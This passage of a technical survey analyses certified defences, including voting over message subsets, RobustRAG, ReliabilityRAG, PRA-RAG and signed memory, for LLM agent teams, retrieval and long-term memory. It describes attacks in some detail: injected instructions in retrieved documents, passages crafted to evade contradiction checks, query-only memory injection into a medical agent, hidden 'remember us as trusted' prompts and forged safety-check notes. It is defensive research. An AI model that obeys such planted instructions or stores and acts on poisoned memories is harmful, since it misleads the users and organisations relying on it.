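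Teams whose members all work on the same question can meet such requirements, because each member forms a view on the whole problem. Many teams divide the work instead. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) describes a common pattern in software development, where specialised agents plan, develop and test in a fixed order. A coder that receives one plan from one planner has n = 1, so it cannot take a vote, and a corrupted plan goes straight into the code.

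Sending everything to a final agent does not solve the problem. Suppose a release manager receives a plan, a program and a test report. To tolerate one corrupted message out of three, it must read them one at a time. But it can't tell from the plan alone whether the program works, or from the test report alone whether the program does what the customer wanted. It therefore answers a different question in each of the three base decisions, so a vote among them means little.

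A developer can create the missing redundancy by having three testers run the same tests, or five agents read the same delivery record. The release manager can then take a separate vote on the test result and on each other question. The extra agents add to the cost and must fail independently of one another.

### Teams whose members hold different facts

Recent experiments show that partial evidence can badly mislead a language model. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 decision problems based on an experimental design from social psychology. Every member of a team receives the same facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also receives facts of its own, and the team can find the right answer only by combining them.

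In one problem, four agents choose where to send evacuees. The shared facts favour West City, beyond a bridge, and East Town, beyond a tunnel. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The agents need all four facts to rule out both destinations and settle on North Hill, the right answer.

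An agent in this team receives three messages. To tolerate one corrupted message with AME, it would have to read them one at a time, so each base decision would rest on the agent's private fact and one other. Two facts can rule out at most one of the wrong destinations, so the base decisions from clean subsets might all be for the same wrong destination. Both certificates would then hold, but the evacuees would still go to the wrong place.

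Li and colleagues did not test AME, but they measured what agents decide from their own facts alone. Across 15 models, accuracy before any discussion was between 8 and 22 per cent. Average accuracy was 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts and 30.1 per cent for teams after discussion. Li and colleagues deliberately chose problems that are hard when the facts are divided among agents. For most of the benchmark, they generated 200 candidates and kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and rarely without them. The low scores therefore do not show how often real teams face such problems.

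In the discussions, the models mostly failed to mention their private facts. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in the first round on 18 problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. Newer models may be better at sharing what they know, but AME withholds messages after the other agents have sent them, so even the best model cannot use a fact missing from its subset.

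Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, improved the discussions themselves. A controller tracks how much the agents disagree and whether recent messages have added anything new, then picks who speaks next and what to ask. On HiddenBench, their best controller averaged 83 per cent accuracy over 12 models, compared with 26 per cent when the agents spoke in a fixed order. It even scored 13 points higher than giving every agent all the facts without discussion. Removing the step that asks an agent who has spoken little for its facts reduced accuracy the most.

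The experiments included no attacker. This step would be a convenient target for one because it draws attention to facts that no other agent can confirm, and AME's vote suppresses messages of that kind. Babu and colleagues prove a guarantee only for the controller. With a chosen probability, its next step is nearly as good as the best available one by the system's own measure, provided that new discussions resemble those used for calibration.

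Some calculations need every message. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the data for 30 programming problems among teams of two to 100 agents. One of the easier problems is to find the largest number in the whole data set. Suppose an agent's nine colleagues report the largest numbers in their own parts, and these are the numbers 1 to 9. The correct answer is 9, but an agent that takes the larger number in each pair and then the median over all 36 pairs gets 7, even without an attack. This result still satisfies the certificate, which guarantees a value between clean proposals.

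The language models in Silo-Bench performed poorly even though they could exchange all their information. The best of the three, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 36.9 per cent of cases. It solved 62 per cent of the problems where one agent can collect partial results, but only 12 per cent of those where any agent may need data from any other, such as sorting. Liu and colleagues found that the agents often gathered enough information and then failed to combine it. AME would add a second obstacle, because each base decision would use only part of that information.

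### Can a language model decide from partial messages without training?

Nobody appears to have published a test of AME itself on a team of language models. Lee and colleagues review other defences for such teams. One selects answers by their senders' reported confidence, which assumes that a Byzantine agent reports its confidence honestly. Another reaches agreement through a leader and has to hold a resource-intensive new election whenever the leader is found to be Byzantine. The closest use of AME's procedure is Sharma's defence for agent memory.

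AME's agents needed training because their networks accept a fixed number of inputs, and a network built for two messages cannot take three. A language model can take a varying number of reports, and experiments with teams that answer the same question suggest that a few reports are often enough.

In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning*, each agent reads at most two other agents' answers per round, without being trained to do so. Accuracy generally rose as the team grew from four agents to nine, even though the limit stayed at two. Over that range, the average across six benchmarks rose by 1.5 points for one small model and 1.8 for another. However, the agents read the answers that scored highest for agreement and consistency, so the result may not hold for randomly chosen pairs.

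*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) limited six GPT-4.1-nano agents to sending and receiving one or two messages per round. Two to four of the agents became hostile during the discussion. Accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions changed by −2.2 to +5.9 points compared with unlimited messages. The largest gain came when four of the six agents were hostile, probably because the limit also kept out bad messages. The language models had no special training, but the program that routed messages between them was trained, and it learned to avoid unhelpful senders.

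Both experiments used questions that an agent can attempt without any messages, so an agent that sees only two of nine answers still has the full question to work from. The payments agent depends more on the reports it receives, because its own records may not show whether the parcel arrived.

A language model may also be less able to resist a corrupted message when k is small. When Fan and colleagues gave an honest agent a message from a single hostile one, the honest agent's accuracy fell by 22 to 61 per cent, depending on the benchmark. With k = 2, a contaminated subset has at most one honest report to contradict the corrupted one, and with k = 1 it has none. This is another reason to accept AME's pessimistic assumption that the attacker controls the answer from every contaminated subset.

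Training could still help by teaching an agent which actions are sensible when most of the evidence is missing. A language model without this training may treat two reports as all the evidence there is. The prompt can state that the model sees only two of nine reports and should pass the case to a human if they are not enough. If most pairs then lead to a referral, the certificate will apply to the referral, and the defence will mainly have created work for people.

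A developer can measure all this on old cases with honest reports and known outcomes. They would run the agent with k = 1, 2, 4 and 9 and record how often the base decisions are right, how often they agree, and how often the ensemble is right. If accuracy is much lower at k = 2 than at k = 9, the task probably lacks the redundancy that AME needs. Fine-tuning the model on random subsets might then improve the base decisions, but it cannot restore evidence that the subsets leave out.

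### The number of model calls

Sun and colleagues could easily compute 36 decisions at every step because their agents' networks for FoodCollector and InventoryManager had only two hidden layers of 64 units each. The payments agent calls a language model for each decision. Suppose its own records take up 1,000 tokens and each report 500. Without the defense, the agent makes one call with 5,500 input tokens. Nine calls with one report each use 13,500 input tokens in total, and 36 calls with two reports each use 72,000, or 13 times as many as the undefended agent. With k = 4, the agent makes 126 calls and uses 378,000 input tokens. The calls do not depend on one another, so the agent can make them in parallel and the delay need not grow in proportion.

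These figures are for one decision by one agent. If all ten agents use the defense with pairs, each round of discussion takes 360 calls.

For the team of 30, where each agent receives 29 messages, the number of subsets grows much faster with k:

| Messages per subset (k) | Calls to use every subset | Most corrupted messages that leave clean subsets in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 14 |
| 2 | 406 | 8 |
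| 3 | 3,654 | 5 |
| 4 | 23,751 | 4 |
| 5 | 118,755 | 3 |

A larger k therefore takes more calls and tolerates fewer corrupted messages. Sampling reduces the number of calls, but smaller subsets can still be the better choice. Trying all 406 pairs takes about half as many calls as the roughly 800 random subsets of five needed against three corrupted messages, and most of the pairs are certain to be clean even if eight messages are corrupted. Reading five messages at a time is worthwhile only if the task requires combining that many and enough colleagues report each piece of evidence. Removing suspected messages first would leave fewer subsets to try and could allow a larger k if the agent removes the right ones.

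## Combining free-text answers from separate documents

Counting votes requires deciding which answers are the same, which is harder when a model writes a sentence than when it picks one of three actions. Suppose a model names the highest mountain ten times, each time from a different passage, and three of the passages are corrupted. The seven honest answers are "Mount Everest" twice, "Everest" twice, "Everest is the highest", "Sagarmatha" and "Chomolungma". The corrupted passages all produce "Mount Fuji". If votes are counted by exact wording, "Mount Fuji" wins by three votes to two, although seven answers name the right mountain. An attacker can repeat the same wording in every corrupted passage, while honest sources have no reason to coordinate theirs. Votes split in the same way when agents answer from stored memories.

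Researchers have developed certificates for text mainly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the retrieved documents correspond to messages. Here n is the number of documents retrieved, C the number corrupted and k the number the model reads at a time. Unlike agents' messages, the documents are ranked by relevance and do not come from a fixed set of senders.

### Answering from each passage alone

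RobustRAG, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, divides the ranked passages into non-overlapping groups of k consecutive passages. The model answers from each group separately. Every passage belongs to exactly one group, so C corrupted passages can affect at most C answers. For example, if the model reads ten passages one at a time and one is corrupted, the other nine answers are the same as they would be without the attack.

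The main certificates cover an attacker who inserts passages. An inserted passage pushes the lowest-ranked one out of the top ten and leaves the other nine unchanged. If groups contain more than one passage, the insertion also moves later passages down one place, which changes which passages are grouped together. For example, if six passages form three pairs, one insertion can leave any of three different sets of clean pairs, and the certificate has to hold for all of them. A team of agents can avoid this by assigning each sender to a fixed group.

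For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a plain vote. Suppose an attacker corrupts C of the n passages. If the winner among the answers from the other n − C passages leads by more than C votes, the attacker cannot change the result, because the corrupted passages add at most C votes to any other answer.

For open questions, it votes on words instead of whole answers:

1. The model answers from each group, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
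2. A program extracts the keywords and key phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer has no effect.
3. It keeps the words whose count reaches a threshold. For short answers, the threshold is the smaller of 3 and one fifth of the number of answers other than "I don't know".
4. The model answers the question again from the surviving words in alphabetical order, without seeing any passage.

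The certification procedure works out which words an attacker could add or keep out. Suppose one of ten passages is corrupted, the nine honest answers all contain information, and the threshold is three. "Everest" appears in seven honest answers, "Nepal" and "Himalayas" in two each, and "Sagarmatha" in one. "Everest" always survives, because an inserted passage cannot reduce its count. The attacker can add only one mention of each word, so "Sagarmatha" can reach only two and "Fuji", which appears in no honest answer, can reach only one. Neither can survive. "Nepal" and "Himalayas" each need one more mention, so the attacker controls whether they survive, and there are four possible lists of surviving words. The procedure runs the final prompt on all four and records the worst answer, so the certified score holds for any inserted text. If the attacker controls more than 15 words, there are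 too many lists to try, and the procedure records a score of zero.

This reasoning requires the threshold to be higher than the number of corrupted answers. Otherwise the attacker can insert any word, including words found in no honest answer. The published pseudocode does not check this condition, and it enumerates only words from the honest answers. The omission could matter with the settings for short answers. If only four honest passages yield an answer, a corrupted fifth brings the threshold down to one, and every word the attacker writes survives. Such cases may be common, because in a later study of the same 100 news questions only 26 per cent of the retrieved documents contained the answer word for word. If the program used in the experiments also lacks the check, some of the certified scores for keywords are too high.

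Reducing long answers to keywords loses a lot of information, so Xiang and colleagues offer a second method that combines the groups while the model is writing. At each step, the model computes next-token probabilities from each group separately, and the program adds them up. If the top token leads the runner-up by more than η, it becomes the next token. Otherwise, the model uses the token it would have chosen without any passages.

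Each probability is at most 1, so C corrupted groups can change a lead by at most C. If the honest lead exceeds η + C, the leading token is certain to appear. If the honest lead is at most η − C, the token chosen without passages is certain to appear. Between these limits, if the lead exceeds C − η, the attacker can decide which of the two tokens appears but cannot introduce a third. The procedure then follows both branches and scores every complete answer that could result. For any other lead, it cannot certify the answer.

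### What RobustRAG certified

Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which were common in 2024 but are weak by current standards. They used 100 news questions from RealtimeQA, 100 Google queries from Natural Questions, and 50 requests for short biographies. The table shows Mistral-7B's percentage accuracy when it reads each of ten passages separately.

| Questions and method | No attack | Certified, one passage inserted | Certified, one passage rewritten |
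|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, vote | 81 | 71 | 59 |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 71 | 38 | 28 |
| RealtimeQA, token by token | 62 | 37 | 23 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 61 | 26 | 20 |
| Natural Questions, token by token | 62 | 29 | 13 |

Certified accuracy on the same news questions roughly halves when answers are free text instead of choices from a fixed list. The last column is the relevant one for agent teams, where an attacker replaces another agent's report. Rewriting a passage is a stronger attack than inserting one because it can destroy the most useful passage, while an insertion displaces only the lowest-ranked one. A response counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so "Everest or Fuji" would pass if the reference answer were "Everest".

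Two known attacks reduced the undefended model's accuracy on the open news questions to between 5 and 16 per cent, while the keyword method stayed at 72 per cent. If the certified figure is sound, the keyword method's accuracy under the worst possible inserted passage is between 38 and 72 per cent. Another model graded the biographies out of 100. The certified scores for Mistral-7B were between 45.6 and 51.2, compared with 78.4 for the undefended model without an attack. The 45.6 is an estimate, because some requests had over 1,000 possible answers and Xiang and colleagues graded a random 100 of them.

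All of these certificates were computed in experiments. An agent under attack cannot compute them, because the procedure needs the honest passages and the correct answer. AME's test for a benign action needs only the votes the agent has just counted, so the agent can run it during an attack.

### Finding documents that do not contradict one another

The keyword method discards most of the passages' content. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana et al., 2025) instead uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. A smaller model trained to detect contradictions between two statements compares every pair of answers, which takes 45 comparisons for ten documents. The program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers never contradict one another, choosing the set with higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. With up to 20 documents, a computer can check every possible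 set, roughly one million at most, in milliseconds. The main model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the answer.

If the contradiction model never errs and fewer than half of the n documents are corrupted, the chosen set is exactly the honest documents. The honest documents do not contradict one another, so they form a contradiction-free set of more than n/2 documents. Any contradiction-free set that includes a corrupted document must leave out every honest one, so it has at most C members, the number of corrupted documents, which is fewer than n/2.

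The weak point is the assumption that a corrupted document always gives an answer that contradicts the honest ones. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to change the final answer must use a document that supports a different one. But the program tests the answer each document gives when read alone, while the final answer comes from several documents read together. An attacker could write a document that gives the honest answer when read alone but contains an instruction to change it whenever other documents are present. RobustRAG with single passages avoids this problem because its model never reads a corrupted passage alongside an honest one.

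A second theorem allows for errors by the contradiction model. It requires at most a fifth of the documents to be corrupted. Write m = n − C for the number of honest documents, and choose constants μ between 0 and ½ and δ between 0 and 1. The theorem then limits two error rates:

- The model must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers with probability below μ/m.
- It must miss a contradiction between an honest and a corrupted answer with probability below ((1 − μ)m − 1)/((1 + δ)em), where e is about 2.718.

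Under these conditions, the chance that a corrupted document enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as n grows. For ten documents with two corrupted and μ = ¼, the limits are about 3 and 23 per cent. The first limit is strict, and it tightens as the number of documents grows. The contradiction model in the experiments classified about 91 per cent of ordinary test pairs correctly and 70 per cent of deliberately difficult ones. (Those tests have three categories, so the figures do not translate directly into the two error rates.)

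The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. An attacker has good reason to break this assumption, since a phrase that hides a contradiction with one honest answer will probably also hide contradictions with similar answers. Because the theorem applies only to large n, Shen and colleagues simulated small cases, again with independent errors. Corrupted documents almost never got into the chosen set until about three of 10 documents, or seven of 20, were corrupted.

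In tests with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the method answered 66.0 per cent of questions correctly without an attack, almost the same as the undefended system's 66.6. With an injected instruction in the top document, it scored 59.6, compared with 31.2 for the undefended system and 57.6 for RobustRAG's keyword method. The gain over the keyword method was larger for biographies, where Llama-3.2-3B scored 71 out of 100 with this method and 53 with keywords under the same attack. On news questions for which every document contained the answer, attacks on the last four of ten documents reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy to about 52 per cent with this method and 26 with keywords. These figures come from known attacks, which were not designed to deceive the contradiction model.

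### Sampling documents by trust

For longer lists of documents, Shen and colleagues draw D small groups at random, choosing highly ranked documents more often, and apply the same search to the groups' answers. If corrupted documents hold a share w of the total sampling weight, a group of k documents contains no corrupted ones with probability (1 − w)^k. In the paper's example, where w = 0.1, k = 2 and D = 20, the chance that more than half the groups are free of corrupted documents is at least 97.86 per cent by a standard bound, and about 99.8 per cent when calculated exactly.

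However, a clean majority is enough only if the contradiction model is perfect. With an imperfect one, the theorem holds only if at most a fifth of the groups are contaminated. In the example, 19 per cent are contaminated on average, which leaves almost no margin. By the same bound, a 97.86 per cent chance of keeping the contaminated share below a fifth would require about 19,000 groups.

The weights also help explain why the method still performed decently in tests where an attacker had corrupted 20 of 50 documents. The corrupted documents were the 20 lowest-ranked, and because each document has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, they held less than 4 per cent of the total weight. Corrupting the top four documents would give the attacker about 35 per cent of the weight and contaminate more than half of all pairs. Such weights are reasonable for a search engine, whose operator has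 spent years making the top places hard to capture, but a team of agents would need a comparable reason to trust one agent more than another.

### Choosing a central combination of texts

*PRA-RAG* chooses among overlapping combinations of retrieved texts before the language model writes anything. It represents each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. In the main experiments, it retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 combinations of three. It joins the three embeddings in each combination into one long vector and measures the angles between these vectors. For each combination, it finds the smallest angle that includes more than half of all combinations, then selects the combination for which this angle is smallest. The language model receives a weighted average of the selected texts' embeddings, with more weight on texts that resemble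 the question.

The guarantee limits how far an attack can move the selected combination. Let R be an angle such that, whichever C texts the attacker changes, more than half the combinations still lie within R of the original choice. The program picks the choice that has more than half the combinations within the smallest angle, so after an attack that angle is at most R. The two majorities share at least one combination, so the new choice is at most 2R from the original. Because the method only approximates the central combination, the limit in practice is three times an estimated R.

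This works only if most combinations are clean, the same condition as for AME's median. One corrupted text among eight leaves 35 of the 56 combinations clean, but two leave only 20. To be safe against 21 contaminated combinations, the program estimates R as the angle that reaches 50 of the 56, so that at least 29 of those 50 are clean.

The resulting limits are very loose. Under attack, they averaged between 69 and 89 degrees for Mistral-7B and between 99 and 134 degrees for Vicuna-7B. Vectors at 90 degrees have no similarity by this measure, so the proof for Vicuna does not rule out that an attack replaces the original text with an unrelated one. A small angle would not prove that the answer is unchanged either, because a text with one wrong date may lie very close to the correct version.

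Showing that the selected combination is clean requires the further assumption that most clean combinations lie close together and every contaminated one lies clearly outside that cluster. *PRA-RAG* states this assumption in its appendix, although its main text says that the method does not need strict separation. The main text can be right about the limit on movement, but not about the claim that the method picks clean texts.

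When there are more than 200 combinations, the program samples 200 of them. The accompanying proof shows that the angle measured in the sample is probably no larger than the true one. For a safety limit, however, the danger is that the sample underestimates the angle. The paper acknowledges that it cannot rule this out in general and reports that the differences were typically within 3 per cent.

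The method did well against known attacks. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions and one corrupted text among eight, the attacker's answer appeared in 1 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent without a defence and 9 per cent with RobustRAG's keyword method. Accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 26 per cent without a defence and 66 per cent with the keyword method. The tests focused on false information rather than injected instructions.

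### When do two agents agree?

All these methods need some measure of whether two texts agree. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) examines that measure in a team of ten agents, two of them Byzantine. Each agent judges whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and gives its reasons. The protocol takes the most common verdict and looks for at least five agents who gave it and whose statements have similar embeddings. Those agents then sign a record of both the verdict and the shared meaning. If the protocol finds no such group, it can certify the verdict alone or abort.

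Counting votes is enough to certify the verdict. As in AME's vote, a lead of more than C votes, the most the attacker can contribute, proves that the leading verdict also came first among the honest agents. Xu and colleagues prove that a test of meaning cannot extend this guarantee to more cases. Their proof for the test of meaning requires more than (n + C)/2 agents to agree, which is at least seven of the ten. That leaves at most three votes for any other verdict, so the lead is at least four and the simple count certifies the verdict too. In an experiment with 50 claims, both rules certified the same 72 per cent when the Byzantine agents wrote without seeing the honest statements, and the same 64 per cent when they saw them first.

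Similar wording can give false confidence when the winning answer lacks a three-vote lead. In one round, five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. The two Byzantine agents sided with the three, and the protocol's fixed order broke the tie in favour of "support". The five supporting statements were similar enough that the protocol certified the honest minority's view. Xu and colleagues now require a lead of at least one vote, which stops this attack, but the full guarantee requires a lead of three.

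Embeddings were also poor at detecting corrupted reasons. The protocol accepts statements within 0.65 radians of a central one, but a tenth of the honest statements were more than 0.99 radians from the honest centre. Attacks that kept the honest verdict and changed only the reasoning were typically 0.58 to 0.85 radians away, closer than many honest statements. With the filter set to reject 5 per cent of honest statements, a specially trained embedding model caught at most 8 per cent of these attacks, while a simple comparison of words caught 38 to 80 per cent. For agents that explain themselves freely, this casts doubt on the separation that *PRA-RAG* assumes.

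A stricter output format helped much more than a better measure, because it reduced the spread among honest statements about twentyfold. The payments agent should therefore ask the model for an action, an amount and the numbers of the reports it relied on, and vote on those fields but not on the written explanation.

### Separate groups or overlapping subsets

RobustRAG's separate groups need far fewer model calls than AME's overlapping subsets. The table shows how many calls each method takes and how many corrupted messages it can tolerate while most groups stay clean.

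| Messages (n) | Read together (k) | Separate groups: calls | Separate groups: corrupted messages tolerated | All subsets: calls | All subsets: corrupted messages tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 84 | 1 |
| 29 | 2 | 15 | 7 | 406 | 8 |
| 29 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,654 | 5 |
| 29 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 118,755 | 3 |

With nine reports, overlapping subsets tolerate no more corrupted messages than separate groups do. In larger teams overlap helps a little, because several corrupted messages sometimes fall into the same subset and so affect fewer subsets in total, whereas an attacker can place each corrupted message in a different separate group. Separate groups tolerate a corrupted share of about 1/(2k), while all subsets together tolerate 1 − 2^(−1/k), which is about 0.69/k when k is large. In a very large team, overlap therefore raises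 the tolerated share by at most 39 per cent, however many calls the agent makes. The proportional gain can be larger in a smaller team, because the number of tolerated messages must be a whole number. In the last row of the table, for example, it rises from two to three.

Measured running times depend heavily on the implementation. Xiang and colleagues found RobustRAG only 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than an undefended system, because ten short prompts take less work than ten long ones. *PRA-RAG* reports about 27 seconds per question for RobustRAG's keyword method and 6 for its own method, which needs embeddings for every combination but generates only one final answer. With 16 texts instead of eight, its method took 68 seconds, and sampling reduced this to 11.

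Overlap has a clearer advantage when an answer needs facts from two messages. In the earlier example of the misdelivered parcel, 20 of the 36 possible pairs contain both where the courier left it and where the customer lives, whatever the order of the reports. With separate pairs, the number of groups containing both facts depends on the order. It is four of the five if the two kinds of report alternate, and zero if the four courier reports come first. A developer who does not know in advance which colleague will find which fact cannot choose a good order.

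Overlap helps little if each fact appears in only one document. Two particular texts out of eight occur together in six of *PRA-RAG*'s 56 combinations, and the method picks a typical combination whether or not it is complete. The paper's results on HotpotQA, a set of questions written to require several documents, are mixed. Under attack, Mistral-7B answered 37 per cent correctly with *PRA-RAG* and 56 per cent with RobustRAG's keywords, while Vicuna-7B scored 49 and 31. The comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap, because *PRA-RAG* also replaces the texts with an average of their embeddings.

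The method of Shen and colleagues could in principle connect two facts, because the model reads the chosen documents together at the end. But before comparing the answers, the program removes every document from which the model answers "I don't know", and a document that contains only half of what the question requires is likely to produce that answer.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and defending each separately, though they have not tested this. The model would identify where the courier left the parcel, then where the customer lives, and compare the two answers. The conclusion has a certificate only if both answers do. The keyword method gave certificates in 38 per cent of cases on the news questions. At that rate, both answers would have certificates in about 14 per cent of cases if the two were independent.

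## Agent memory: random subsets, verdict votes and signed entries

An agent's long-term memory works much like a set of retrieved documents, except that the agent keeps adding notes on past tasks. When a new question arrives, a search retrieves the notes whose embeddings are most similar to the question's and puts them in the prompt. If several agents share a memory, each note is in effect a message to every agent that later retrieves it. Sharma's defence, SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval), protects this memory with signatures and with votes over random subsets of the retrieved notes.

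### How a false entry misleads later sessions

Suppose the payments agent saves a note after each case. In March, a customer gets it to record that refunds below $500 no longer need a delivery check. In May, someone else asks for a $120 refund, the agent's memory search finds the note, and the agent pays without checking delivery. The attacker takes no part in the May conversation, and nothing in it looks suspicious.

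Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, planted entries of this kind just by asking questions. One of their targets was a medical agent that uses past cases as examples. The attacker asks about patient A and adds that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent repeats this in its reasoning and stores the exchange. The attacker repeats the question several times, each time with less of the added text, until the memory contains ordinary-looking questions about A, answered from B's records. When another user asks about A, the agent follows these examples. On average, the attack got its records stored in 98.2 per cent of attempts and produced the intended reasoning in 76.8 per cent. The attack requires a memory that all users share.

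An outsider may be able to corrupt an agent's memory without even having an account. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that save text from web pages or emails because the text contains an instruction to save it, because it seems relevant, or because they are summarising a long session. An instruction hidden in a web page normally works only while the page is in the prompt, whereas one successful write to memory can affect every later session. Companies already exploit this. Microsoft (2026) found over 50 prompts from 31 companies, hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons, with instructions to remember a company as a trusted source. In the tests in *MemPoison* (2026), false entries corrupted answers more often when they came through tools or other agents than when they came from users.

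### What signatures exclude

The first part of SMSR signs every memory entry. When the agent saves a note, a server uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, the session number and the time. At retrieval, the system checks the code and ignores any entry that lacks a valid one. An attacker who can write to the database but does not have the key has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid code. In Sharma's trials, attacks of this kind succeeded 93 to 100 per cent of the time without a defence and never succeeded with signatures.

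Signatures do not help when a false entry enters through the agent itself, because the server signs it like any other. Attacks by legitimate users still succeeded in 93 to 100 per cent of trials. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* reports the same weakness for a hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory. The plugin forged notes that a safety check had already taken place, and with signatures as the only defence, these notes deceived two GPT models in 99 to 100 per cent of trials.

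*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the agent reads a poisoned page and saves a summary in its own words. The summary has a valid signature that identifies the agent as its author. The system therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one and blocks sensitive actions that trace back to an outside source. This works only to the extent that the system identifies those influences correctly.

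### Can a filter work from content alone?

Sharma argues that signatures are necessary because no filter that looks only at content can give a certificate. By Sharma's theorem, every deterministic filter of this kind lets at least one false entry through. The theorem assumes that for any question and any similarity threshold, some fluent text is at least that similar to the question. The attacker adds a false claim to such a text, which should barely change the embedding if the text is long.

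This proof covers filters that compare a similarity score with a threshold, but not every content filter. A filter that rejects everything is deterministic, looks only at content and lets no false entry through, so the theorem is false as stated. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a filter that scored entries for trustworthiness did this, rejecting all 23 candidates and leaving the memory empty.

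A narrower claim, that a useful filter can catch implausible entries but not plausible false ones, is easier to defend and needs no assumption about embeddings. Suppose a company's approval limit could be either $5,000 or $50,000, and honest staff would record it in the same sentence with the right figure. A filter that accepts the honest entry in both cases must also accept the false one, because the entry that is false under one limit is the honest entry under the other. This is consistent with Sharma's experiments, in which fluent false policies got past a filter for keywords, unusual wording and unusual topics in every trial.

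Sharma's conclusion that a certificate requires a record of origin is also too strong. The theorem does not apply to SMSR's second part, as Sharma notes, and that part requires only a limit on the number of false entries. Signatures are one way to enforce this limit, as they are for messages between agents.

Origin matters more directly when an agent acts on its memory. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) used a program to check every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Judging entries by content failed in three steps, with the agent saving untrusted text, paraphrasing it, and acting on the paraphrase. A rule based on origin held in all 3,270 reachable states. It labels each entry by its origin when the agent writes it, and lets untrusted material lead to an action only if two independent trusted sources or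 the user confirm it.

### Five answers from random subsets

SMSR's second part, the vote over random subsets, deals with false entries that have valid signatures. The agent answers several times, each time using k randomly chosen entries from the m retrieved. A judge model labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and the agent returns the first answer with the most common label. The main experiments use m = 20, k = 5 and five runs, which take ten model calls including the judge's.

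With one false entry in the pool, a run has a 5/20 chance of including it. The bound assumes that every contaminated run produces the attacker's answer and that the attacker needs at least three of the five. For independent draws, the chance of at least three is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.0879 + 0.0146 + 0.0010 = 0.104

With two false entries, the clean share of subsets is (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) = 0.553, and with three it is (15 × 14 × 13)/(20 × 19 × 18) = 0.399. The same sum then gives the other bounds:

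| False entries in the pool | Clean share of subsets | Bound on attack success, five runs | Pool needed for a bound of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.104 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.402 | 39 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.684 | 57 |

The certificate is therefore useful against one false entry but weak against two. With three, most subsets contain a false entry, so more runs would raise the bound further. A larger pool would help, but it would also make any given true entry less likely to appear in a run.

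### When identical false answers win

The judge labels the answers because counting exact strings splits the honest vote, as it did when "Mount Fuji" beat the differently worded names for Everest. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. If two of five runs answer "The limit is $50,000" and the other three say in different words that they lack the policy, the false answer wins with two votes against one for each of the others. With labels, the three clean answers all count as "neither" and win.

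Sharma compared the two ways of counting on the same answers, in 15 trials with a small memory. The attack succeeded in 14 trials when a program counted strings and in two when it counted labels. The label result was low by chance, however, and over 450 trials 37.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against the label vote.

A string count is not quite as weak as Sharma's analysis suggests. If all the clean answers differ, a single false answer only ties with them, whereas Sharma says it usually wins. Two identical false answers would win outright, and that is still easy in the small memory, where at least two of the five runs are contaminated 75 per cent of the time.

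### What the experiments measured

Sharma tested SMSR on an assistant for a fictional company that answers staff questions on topics such as expense limits, data retention and passwords. Each of the 15 scenarios had a true answer and a false one that the attacker wanted the assistant to give. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both agent and judge. Sharma ran each scenario 30 times per setting, for a total of 450 trials per setting.

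The larger memory held 20 true entries, enough to fill the pool of 20. The smaller one held ten, so the pool contained those ten and the false entries. The attacker inserted either direct statements of the false policy or paraphrases of it.

| Pool | False entries | Bound | Measured, direct statements | Measured, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% | 43.1% |
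| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 96.2% |

The measured rates are close to the bounds, which means a contaminated run nearly always gave the attacker's answer. The bound's worst-case assumption is therefore realistic for this model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had an attack success rate of 8.0 per cent with the larger memory. In a more realistic test of 150 trials, the attacker used only ordinary questions and the agent wrote the false entry itself. SMSR reduced attack success from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent.

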